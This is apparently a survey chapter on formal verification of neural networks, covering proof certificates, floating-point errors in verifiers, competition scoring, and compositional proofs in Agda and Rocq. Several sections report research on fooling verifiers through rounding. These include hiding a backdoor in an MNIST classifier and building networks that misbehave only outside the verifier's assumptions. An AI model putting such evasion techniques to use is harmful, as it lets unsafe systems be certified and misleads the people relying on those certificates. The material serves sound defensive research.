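| 1 | −y ≤ −1.5 | the query |
| 1 | y − 2·f2 + f1 ≤ 0 | the output |
| 2 | f2 − z2/2 ≤ 1/2 | upper edge of f2's triangle |
| 1 | z1 − f1 ≤ 0 | lower edge for f1 |
| 1 | z2 + x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | the weights of f2 |
| 1 | 2·x1 + x2 − z1 ≤ 0 | the weights of f1 |
| 3 | −x1 ≤ 0 | the square |

The sum is 0 ≤ −0.5. The checker must separately confirm that the triangle is correct, which depends on z2 lying between −1 and 1.

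Gokavarapu proves that if a system with d variables has no solution, some certificate has at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The toy query has seven variables, so eight multipliers are enough, and the certificate above uses seven. This bound limits the size of each leaf but not the number of leaves. The format is also stricter than Marabou's because it requires exact cancellation. A solver that uses floating point must first convert its multipliers to fractions that cancel exactly, while Marabou's check allows small leftover coefficients as long as the largest value stays negative.

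### Proofs from the fastest verifiers

The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors, and users generally have to trust their UNSAT verdicts. Elboher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing network verifiers provide no formal proofs. VNN-COMP awards points for the verdict itself, so tools don't need to supply certificates. Certificates would be especially useful for surprising results, such as the 200 proofs about small transformers that ACT reported.

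Linear bound propagation already calculates most of what a certificate needs. The multipliers in the last table are the ones that produced the earlier bound y ≤ 1 − 3·x1. When α,β-CROWN chooses slopes for the lower lines of its ReLUs, or a multiple β for a split, it in effect chooses multipliers for a certificate. If a tool saved these numbers, a checker could repeat the calculation without searching for good values, much as TorchLean replays imported bounds.

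The difficulty is the amount of supporting evidence required. Each triangle depends on a lower and an upper limit for its neuron, and those limits need certificates too. In a network with 1,750 hidden neurons, like the CORA classifiers, a single leaf could depend on up to 3,500 limits. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues left support for this kind of reasoning to future work, noting that Marabou's proofs would then also have to justify linear relaxations.

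NeuralSAT's search suits a proof tree because it splits on phases, but a complete proof would also have to justify every conflict clause the search used. A contradiction vector can justify such a clause. In the toy query, the vector (0, 0, 1) proves the clause that f2's neuron must be active. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) designs a solver around such clauses and combines the certificates from all its cases into one tree, but it outlines planned experiments and reports no results. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues knew of no clause-learning verifier that derived its clauses from UNSAT proofs.

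## Tests that caught verifiers giving wrong answers

By 2020, researchers had occasionally seen incorrect results from Reluplex and from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to produce such errors systematically. They exploited rounding to find images that violated robustness claims MIPVerify had proved. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also exploited rounding, building a network for which MIPVerify reliably gives wrong answers.

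### One sum, two answers

A 64-bit floating-point number has room for 53 binary digits. Just above 2^53 it can represent only even numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 2^53 rounds the result back to 2^53. Szász (2025) shows in slides how this makes a sum depend on the order of addition:

(2^53 + 1) + 1 = 2^53

(1 + 1) + 2^53 = 2^53 + 2

The second answer is correct. In the first sum, each 1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it.

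A network file lists the weights but doesn't fix the order of addition. A CPU and a GPU may add the same terms in different orders, and some fast convolution algorithms calculate different intermediate terms. The resulting rounding errors are tiny in ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by at most a millionth, too little to switch any ReLU on or off, but the outputs still fluctuated irregularly.

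### Images at the edge of a proof

Errors this small can break a robustness claim only if the claim barely holds, so Jia and Rinard constructed such claims. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and picked images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They then dimmed each image until MIPVerify could prove robustness at one brightness but not at another less than 10⁻⁷ away. Next they used MIPVerify to find the image within the radius that came closest to changing class. Finally, they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until the network, running in PyTorch, misclassified it.

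They tried 32 images from each dataset on five of PyTorch's methods for computing convolutions, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 attempts with the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the other four. MIPVerify's verdict on an image was the same for all five methods, so the differences come from the arithmetic of the running networks.

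These results don't show how often an ordinary proof is wrong, because Jia and Rinard adjusted every image to sit at the edge of robustness. Looser bounds gave some protection against the attack. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so there were no false proofs to exploit.

That protection disappears if the attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron had the largest bias that would still keep it inactive throughout the region. CROWN proved that the neuron never became active and declared the network robust. The competing class had a score of only 10⁻⁷, so a rounding error that activated the neuron could change the predicted class. They found inputs that did this for all five PyTorch methods.

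### A network built around a rounding error

Zombori and colleagues designed a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two classes. When x is at most 0.5, one of its neurons adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2^54. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the sum is 1 and the network chooses one class. At x = 0.75, the neuron outputs 0 and the network chooses the other class.

MIPVerify passes its equations to a general-purpose solver, which may calculate in a different order. If the solver computes ω + 1 − ω, the 1 disappears and the neuron seems to output 0 everywhere, so the network seems to have only one class.

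Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether a network gives every input between 0 and 1 the same class as 0.75. Half of that range actually gets the other class. They tried 8,500 combinations of ω and a second parameter with three different solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly reported UNSAT, meaning that no input gets a different class, every time.

A weight of 2^54, about 18 million billion, is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2. At ω = 2^54, between 92% and 99% of the resulting networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and at larger values of ω, all of them fooled it.

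Zombori and colleagues also used the trick to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. The trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, and that pixel is black in every MNIST image. The verifier missed the backdoor completely, so a dishonest developer could use this method to get an unsafe network certified. The researchers suggest defending against this by making very small random changes to the weights, which would stop ω and −ω from cancelling. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

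### Networks that detect where they run

In that attack, the running network computes the correct value and the verifier gets it wrong. The reverse can also happen. Szász, describing work with Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, gives the example of a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers. A sum like the one with 2^53 can similarly reveal the order of addition. Murray explains that the environment in which the network runs triggers such a backdoor. The network can work correctly wherever the verifier's assumptions hold and incorrectly when it runs elsewhere.

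A common precaution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For (2^53 + 1) + 1, this gives a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4, which includes both possible answers. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, no rounding occurs, so the range is just 2^53 + 2. A verifier that adds in the second order therefore includes the exact sum but excludes 2^53, the answer another machine would return if it added in the first order.

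Szász concludes that none of the existing verifiers was sound for floating-point networks, and that verification has to take the deployment environment into account.

### What removes each kind of error

A false proof can come from a programming mistake in the verifier, rounding in its calculations, or a running network that doesn't compute the function the verifier analysed. The last two are numerical errors, and Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify can exploit both at once. The table shows which remedies work for each cause.

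| Cause | Exact arithmetic in the verifier | Proof checker | Theorem in a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake | No | Yes, for the steps that the proof covers | Yes, if it is about the code that runs |
| Rounding in the verifier | Yes | Yes, if the checker calculates exactly or rounds safely | Yes, if it covers the program's arithmetic |
| Network differs when it runs | No | No | Only if it models the network's rounding |

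Marabou, for example, starts its proofs after it has simplified the query, so a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the simplification. The Dafny certifier of Tobler and colleagues deals with the first two causes, because its theorem is about its own code and the code uses exact fractions.

The third cause can produce a wrong answer even when the proof about real numbers is perfect. For the toy network, the bound y ≤ 1 − 3·x1 holds throughout the square. But with inputs x1 = 10⁻⁸ and x2 = 1, a 32-bit version of the network rounds both 2·x1 + x2 and x2 − x1 to 1, so it returns y = 2 − 1 = 1, slightly above the bound. The robustness claim still holds because its threshold is 1.5.

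### Disputed answers in the competition

Rounding also affects SAT verdicts, which are supposed to be easy to confirm. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years.

They therefore scored the results twice. The official ranking counted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. The alternative accepted outputs that missed the violation by up to one in a million. When a tool supplies a valid counterexample, every tool that reported UNSAT on the same task is wrong, so accepting more counterexamples produces more wrong answers:

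| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts of wrong answers include SAT verdicts submitted without a counterexample. But each tool's wrong answers rose by the same number as its accepted UNSAT verdicts fell, so the tolerance affected only claims that tools reported as proved.

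SobolBox's high numbers are expected, because it samples inputs and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The other tools' extra errors may be correct answers. For example, the claim that the toy network's y stays below 1.0000005 is true, because y never exceeds 1. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the corner (0, 1) counts as a counterexample, so a verifier would lose points for proving the claim.

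Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 for this reason. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the property's constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the output meets its constraints exactly, the counterexample counts against tools that reported UNSAT. If the output misses them by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points but no other tool loses any. A tolerance therefore can't explain the 86 penalties that NeuralSAT received on one benchmark that year.

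The new rule makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference output is still rounded, so a borderline counterexample might fail with a different version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rule a compromise.

### Benchmarks with known answers

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer to the hard tasks, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some proposers deliberately include false claims, such as the roughly 18% of CIFAR-100 tasks in 2025 that had known adversarial examples. But many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack finds the counterexample, the tool reports SAT without running its proof code, so the task doesn't reveal bugs in that code.

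*SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this problem with counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. Its developers trained networks to misclassify chosen inputs but classify most others correctly and robustly. They then removed any task for which an attack easily found a counterexample. The remaining tasks contain 206 planted counterexamples, and a verifier that reports UNSAT on any of these tasks is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. One of these tools won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, so the absence of wrong answers on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that a verifier's code is correct.

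The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of *SoundnessBench* for the 2025 competition. Every task in that version has a counterexample, and the tools' developers know this, so a developer could stop a tool from reporting UNSAT on those tasks. The test works better when developers can't tell which claims are false. The method also suits transformers, and running it on ACT would help show whether the tool's 200 transformer proofs can be trusted.

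SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the 2025 competition, contains both true and false claims, with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. He turned each into a network with one hidden layer, using the same idea as the NP-hardness proof, so a verifier should find a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The satisfiable half catches false proofs, and the unsatisfiable half tests whether a tool can prove true claims, which a benchmark with only false claims can't test.

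Both benchmarks mainly test for programming mistakes. They use artificial networks, and a verifier can pass them and still have bugs in code that the benchmarks never reach. A stronger safeguard would be to require proofs for UNSAT verdicts, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. It uses interval arithmetic with safe rounding, which Murray describes as an established remedy for errors inside a verifier. The competition results don't show how much safe rounding hurts PyRAT's performance, because PyRAT differs from the tools ranked above it in many other ways.

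ERAN also includes the network's own rounding in its bounds. Murray compared ERAN with the Lipschitz method for floating-point networks on five image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. "Exact" means the method ignores the network's rounding. The 32-bit results for the Lipschitz method use its tightest error terms. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.

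| Images | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.4 | 17.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3 | 3.0 | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5 | 52.1 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The 32-bit figures favour ERAN, because Murray used a modified configuration that leaves out some of the rounding. He did so because ERAN's own 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. ERAN adds an error allowance for every multiplication, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. The Lipschitz method subtracts a single total from the final margin. In 32-bit mode, the Lipschitz method was also faster, taking 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The networks' training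 again favoured the Lipschitz method.

Wider networks lose more certificates to rounding. When Murray widened the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons on a particle-physics task, the loss under the basic method rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points.

Number format matters more. Both methods kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's error bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to each neuron, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is far below 1. For a CIFAR-10 image and 16-bit numbers, the product is 3,072 × 1/2,048 = 1.5. This is a serious limitation because hardware accelerators often use low-precision formats to save time and energy.

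Murray's bounds hold for any order of addition within a weighted sum, even if the network detects the order, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. The bounds don't cover operations that an accelerator fuses together or computes by its own method. TensorFlow departs from the standard rules by replacing extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper but not in Rocq.

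Other approaches model floating-point arithmetic in more detail but have handled only small networks. FMIPVerify adapts mixed-integer programming to floating-point networks. Its developers tested it on images reduced to 7×7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Other tools translate the network into a C program and pass it to a general program verifier that supports floating-point numbers. Murray reports that the benchmark for these tools includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters and that the tools solve few of its tasks.

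Mixed-integer solvers that use exact fractions also exist, but Jia and Rinard doubted in 2020 that they would be fast enough. An exact solver would remove only the verifier's own rounding. Its results would apply to a network that calculates exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered one. They recommend that every sound verifier state which implementations of a network its results cover.

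A simpler precaution is to prove a slightly stronger claim than necessary, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999. Jia and Rinard argue that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. Without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how large the safety margin must be, and an attacker who controls the weights can make the error larger.

### Networks that calculate exactly

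Developers can design a network that has no rounding instead of modelling the rounding. The toy network is already close to this because its weights are whole numbers. If its inputs are multiples of 1/256, so is every value inside it, and 32-bit numbers can store all of these values exactly. The order of addition then makes no difference, and a theorem about real numbers applies directly to the running network.

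Jia and Rinard describe a more general version, in which every neuron's output is a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. The exact value of any weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the computer's error is always less than half of s₀·s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. This error limit can be very loose, so the same network can give identical results on different hardware.

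This requires rounding each neuron's output to a multiple of s₀, so the output changes in steps instead of continuously. Developers also have to round the weights, then verify and deploy the rounded network.

Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights or neuron outputs limited to −1 and 1. Jia and Rinard note that verification of these networks can be both sound and complete, but that researchers have studied robust training for them much less. The traffic-sign benchmark suggests how much accuracy binarisation loses. A fully binary network classifies 81.5% of German traffic signs correctly, while two networks in which about 0.1% of the parameters are real numbers reach 95.3% and 96.5%. The fully binary network also works with smaller images, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its weights. These networks aren't easy for current verifiers either, since α,β-CROWN proved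 none of the traffic-sign claims in 2026.

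## Using a solver's result inside a larger proof

A robustness proof concerns a network alone, but a network is often one part of a larger system, such as the steering of a car. Someone who wants to know that the car stays on the road has to reason about the network, the wind and the car's motion together. Network verifiers can't express most of that reasoning, and proof assistants can't handle large networks. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work between them. Given a network N and a safety property Φ of the whole system, they look for a property ψ of the network that makes both of these statements true:

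ψ(N)

for all f: if ψ(f), then Φ(system with f).

A solver proves the first statement, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant. The second statement is about any function f, so its proof doesn't use the network's weights. Together the two statements imply Φ for the system that contains N.

Some automatic tools analyse a network and its surroundings together by computing which states the system can reach after each time step. Their guarantees usually cover a fixed number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred, whereas a proof by induction can cover every future step.

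### A car in a crosswind

The standard example for this approach comes from a 1990 verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so its distance from the centre line must never exceed 3. At each time step the crosswind changes by at most 1, and a sensor reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and returns c, a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is

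if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2·s − r| < 1.25.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda in 2022 that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The arithmetic behind the induction is short. Suppose the car was at p and is now at q, so it has just moved by q − p. In the next step it will move by the same amount, plus the controller's correction c and the change in the wind, g:

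next position = q + (q − p) + c + g.

By ψ, c equals r − 2·s + d for some d smaller than 1.25 in size. The readings are s = q + e₁ and r = p + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the sensor errors. After substitution, p and q cancel:

next position = d + g + e₂ − 2·e₁.

The absolute value of this is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3. So if the last two positions were on the road, both readings were within 3.25, which means ψ applies and the next position is on the road too. The induction starts with the car on the centre line and no wind. The theorem covers the positions at the model's time steps, not the motion between them.

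Daggitt and colleagues used Marabou to prove ψ for a three-layer controller with over 20,000 nodes, which took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Recent Coq formalisations had worked with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. The Agda proof never mentions the weights, so a bigger network would not make it longer. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task is easy and the network far larger than necessary. The car could be controlled without a network, because the formula c = r − 2·s satisfies ψ exactly, with d = 0.

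### One specification, three translations

The solver and the proof assistant must use the same ψ, and it would be easy to write two slightly different versions by hand. Vehicle generates both from one specification, and can also generate a training objective. In Vehicle's language, the claim about the toy network could read:

```
@network
toy : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

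near : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
near x = forall i . 0.5 - epsilon <= x ! i <= 0.5 + epsilon

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x . near x => toy x ! 0 < 1.5
```

The expression "x ! i" means entry i of x. The specification gives the network's name and type but no weights. The user supplies the network as an ONNX file when running Vehicle, along with a value for epsilon, here 0.5. Vehicle then translates the "for all x" in the last line differently for each target:

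| Target | What "for all x" becomes |
|---|---|
| Marabou | A search for one x in the square with y ≥ 1.5 |
| Training | A sample of points in the square, with a penalty such as max(0, y − 1.5) at each |
| Proof assistant | "For all x" again, in a statement about a function whose definition is hidden |

To produce the solver's version, Vehicle checks that the ONNX file has the declared type, negates the property and splits the result into queries that contain no "or". The car's property needs two queries, because c + 2·s − r can be too large or too small. For handwritten digits, Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* uses nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit. Its specification also uses the keyword "foreach" instead of "forall" to repeat the claim over a list of images, so each image gets its own verdict. If a property isn't linear, or mixes "for all" with "there exists",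 Vehicle rejects it and reports which part caused the problem.

Vehicle also converts units. The car's network takes inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for positions from −4 to 4 metres. The user writes the limits in metres, and Vehicle rewrites 3.25 as 0.90625 and the condition c + 2·s − r ≥ 1.25 as

16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25,

where x0 and x1 are the scaled readings and y0 is the network's output. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting proofs about these two kinds of quantity the embedding gap.

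Training against the specification makes a network more likely to satisfy it, but the training penalty is computed only at sampled points, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

CAISAR, a platform written in Why3 and OCaml, has a similar specification language. Its handwritten-digit example, on Frama-C's code server, also states robustness as a "for all" over perturbed images. CAISAR can send a specification to a range of solvers, while the published Vehicle examples use Marabou. But CAISAR can't export to proof assistants, so it helps only with ψ(N), not with the rest of the argument.

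### Storing the verdict and exporting it

Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so running the solver Marabou each time would take too long. Vehicle therefore runs the solver once and stores the queries, the verdicts, and the location and hash of each network file. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and it changes when the file changes. According to Vehicle's manual, the stored data also include any counterexamples the solver found.

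Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* shows the file that Vehicle generates for the car. The file declares the controller as a postulate, a function with a type but no definition. It then states ψ and calls Vehicle in place of giving a proof. Vehicle recomputes the network's hash and reports the stored verdict. If someone has retrained the network since the solver ran, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

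In the 2022 version, this check did not cover the statement itself. A user could change 1.25 to 0.25 in the generated Agda file and Vehicle would not detect the change, because Agda had no way for Vehicle to find the file that made the call.

The 2026 work extends the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In the table, "library" gives the number of new lines written in each prover's own language, and "translator" gives the number of lines of Haskell in Vehicle.

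| Prover | Library | Translator | How ψ(N) enters | Checks the stored verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 396 | 772 | Postulated network and a call to Vehicle | Yes |
| Rocq | 1,158 | 720 | Axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | 178 | 981 | Assumption of a "locale" | No |
| Imandra | 1,739 | 862 | Axiom | No |

Most of the library code defines tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that networks use. Isabelle already included tensors, so its library is short. By comparison, the parts of Vehicle that handle training and solvers contain about 64,000 lines. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four provers.

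The translation is difficult partly because Vehicle has a single type for truth values, while Agda and Rocq distinguish a Boolean, which a program can compute, from a proposition, which may need a proof. The condition of an "if" has to be a Boolean, but a "for all" over real inputs has to be a proposition because the prover cannot compute the answer. If a specification uses the same helper function in both places, Vehicle exports two versions of it. Vehicle's type checker chooses the version needed in each place, so machine-learning users don't have to learn the distinction.

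### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car model moves in discrete steps, but the other main example in the 2026 paper runs in continuous time and needs calculus. In it, a device gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and a network chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the treatment lasts.

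In the standard model that Daggitt and colleagues use, a dose D contributes the following concentration after time t:

D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t)).

Here V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The contribution rises to a peak and then decays. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. When the device gives a new dose, whatever remains from earlier doses can therefore only fall, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. So it is enough for the network to satisfy this ψ:

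current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit.

The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of doses. It took about 1,200 lines of Rocq and used about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries, mainly for algebra, derivatives and limits. Daggitt and colleagues also had to prove a missing fact about the derivative of the larger of two functions, which is now part of Rocq's MathComp Analysis library.

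The peak involves exponentials, which Marabou can't handle exactly. The specification replaces each exponential with decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415, and Rocq proves that the true value lies between them. The Rocq proof works for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ, so checking a patient with different values requires a new run of the solver but no new proof.

The verified network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, and one output, for a total of about 9,000 parameters. Daggitt and colleagues built it to show that a network can meet the specification, and trained it with Vehicle's penalties. They believe their proof is the first in a general-purpose proof assistant to show that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever. But the theorem only rules out overdoses, so a device that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy it.

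### What the larger proof takes on trust

Inside the proof assistant, ψ(N) is an assumption. If Marabou's result is wrong, the theorem about the car can be false even though Agda has checked every other step. A certificate from the solver could eventually replace the assumption. Isabelle's version suits this well because a locale is a set of named assumptions, and every theorem proved inside it holds for any controller with the assumed property. A user who later obtained a checked proof of ψ(N) could supply it and get the theorem about the actual network.

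The trusted base also includes Vehicle. Its developers proved in Agda that its solver queries and training penalties match the specification, but by 2025 they had no such proof for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper argument for the translation up to an intermediate form shared by all four provers, but not for the last step, which writes out the prover's own code. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low because Vehicle's language is small.

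The files printed in their appendix give some reason for doubt. The Agda and Imandra files scale the car's inputs with (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file omits the brackets and has x + 4/8, which means x + 0.5. At x = 3.25, the network in the Rocq model therefore receives 3.75 instead of 0.90625, and Marabou checked no inputs above 0.90625. Rocq can't detect the mistake because it has no definition of the network to test the axiom against. The safety proof still succeeds because it works for any function that satisfies the stated property.

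The medical example has a gap between what the solver checked and what the theorem requires. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification. In the exported file the limit is 30. For concentrations between 29.7 and 30, the solver proved only that the dose is below 0.001, and another property requires every dose to be greater than zero. But at a concentration of exactly 30, ψ allows no dose. The excess is at most about 0.00004, and a device that treated doses below 0.001 as zero would remove it. The exported file contains no such rule, so as printed its axioms contradict ψ instead of implying it.

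Both slips would be easy to fix, and neither affects the general method. A larger proof can also expose mistakes that a solver would miss. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues printed the car's input range in several places as 3.25 ≤ x ≤ −3.25, which no number satisfies. If the real specification used that range, Marabou would report UNSAT for every network. The Agda proof would then fail, because ψ would give no information about the readings the car actually receives. When a robustness claim is verified on its own, no larger proof tests whether it is strong enough to be useful.

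Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that using real numbers in place of floating-point numbers throughout is a source of unsoundness. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions, which is harmless unless the network uses a function such as tanh. The car theorem is sensitive to rounding in principle, because the four terms in its bound add up to exactly 3. If the solver proved ψ with 1.24 instead of 1.25, the theorem would tolerate rounding errors of up to 0.01 in the controller's output.

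### Giving solver queries an agreed meaning

A theorem that relies on a solver's verdict also depends on what the query means, which VNN-LIB 1.0 never defined. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output, so users had to merge networks before verifying them. It also gave users no way to specify whether a query's numbers were real or floating-point.

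In version 2.0, the toy query could look like this, apart from a line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

The word "real" in a query lets the solver ignore rounding. With "float32" instead, the query is about 32-bit arithmetic, and the answer can differ. The neuron in Szász's example computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and the claim that its output is at least 0.5 is true for "real" but can be false for "float32". The new format stops a solver from answering one of these queries when the user asked the other, but it doesn't make any solver sound for floating point.

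Defining the meaning of a query was hard because a query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, with no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which lists everything a model format must specify, including the number types, the shapes of inputs and outputs, and the function that each model computes. Only this theory has to change when ONNX changes. Given such a theory, a query has an exact meaning: it is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true.

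They also formalised the standard in Agda. The formalisation checks that the standard's grammar, types and meaning fit together, and gives other researchers definitions to use in proofs about solvers, translators and proof checkers. It doesn't verify any existing solver. The meaning of the network file remains informal until somebody writes a full network theory for ONNX.

### Proof-carrying code with networks inside

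Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, keeps a program and its safety proof together so that the two stay consistent. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) proposes extending it to "neuro-symbolic" programs, which combine trained neural networks with ordinary code. In this approach, robustness is a refinement type on the network, as in the F* trial, and the rest of the code relies on that type.

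Vehicle already provides part of this by using one specification for training, verification and the larger proof. Komendantskaya wants languages like Vehicle to include certificate checkers that have been proved correct, such as the one in Imandra. She also wants more solvers and provers to choose from, including provers well suited to differential equations and probability.

Her proposal also covers training. A training penalty has to change smoothly as the weights change, but the natural way to score a "for all" claim is by its worst case, which can jump from one input to another. The only established fuzzy logic with "for all" that is both sound and complete has this problem. Komendantskaya points to a recent proposal by Capucci that replaces the worst case with a kind of average over all inputs, which could be weighted towards the bad ones. Proving such a logic sound in Rocq would require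 results about integrals and probability that Rocq's libraries don't yet contain.
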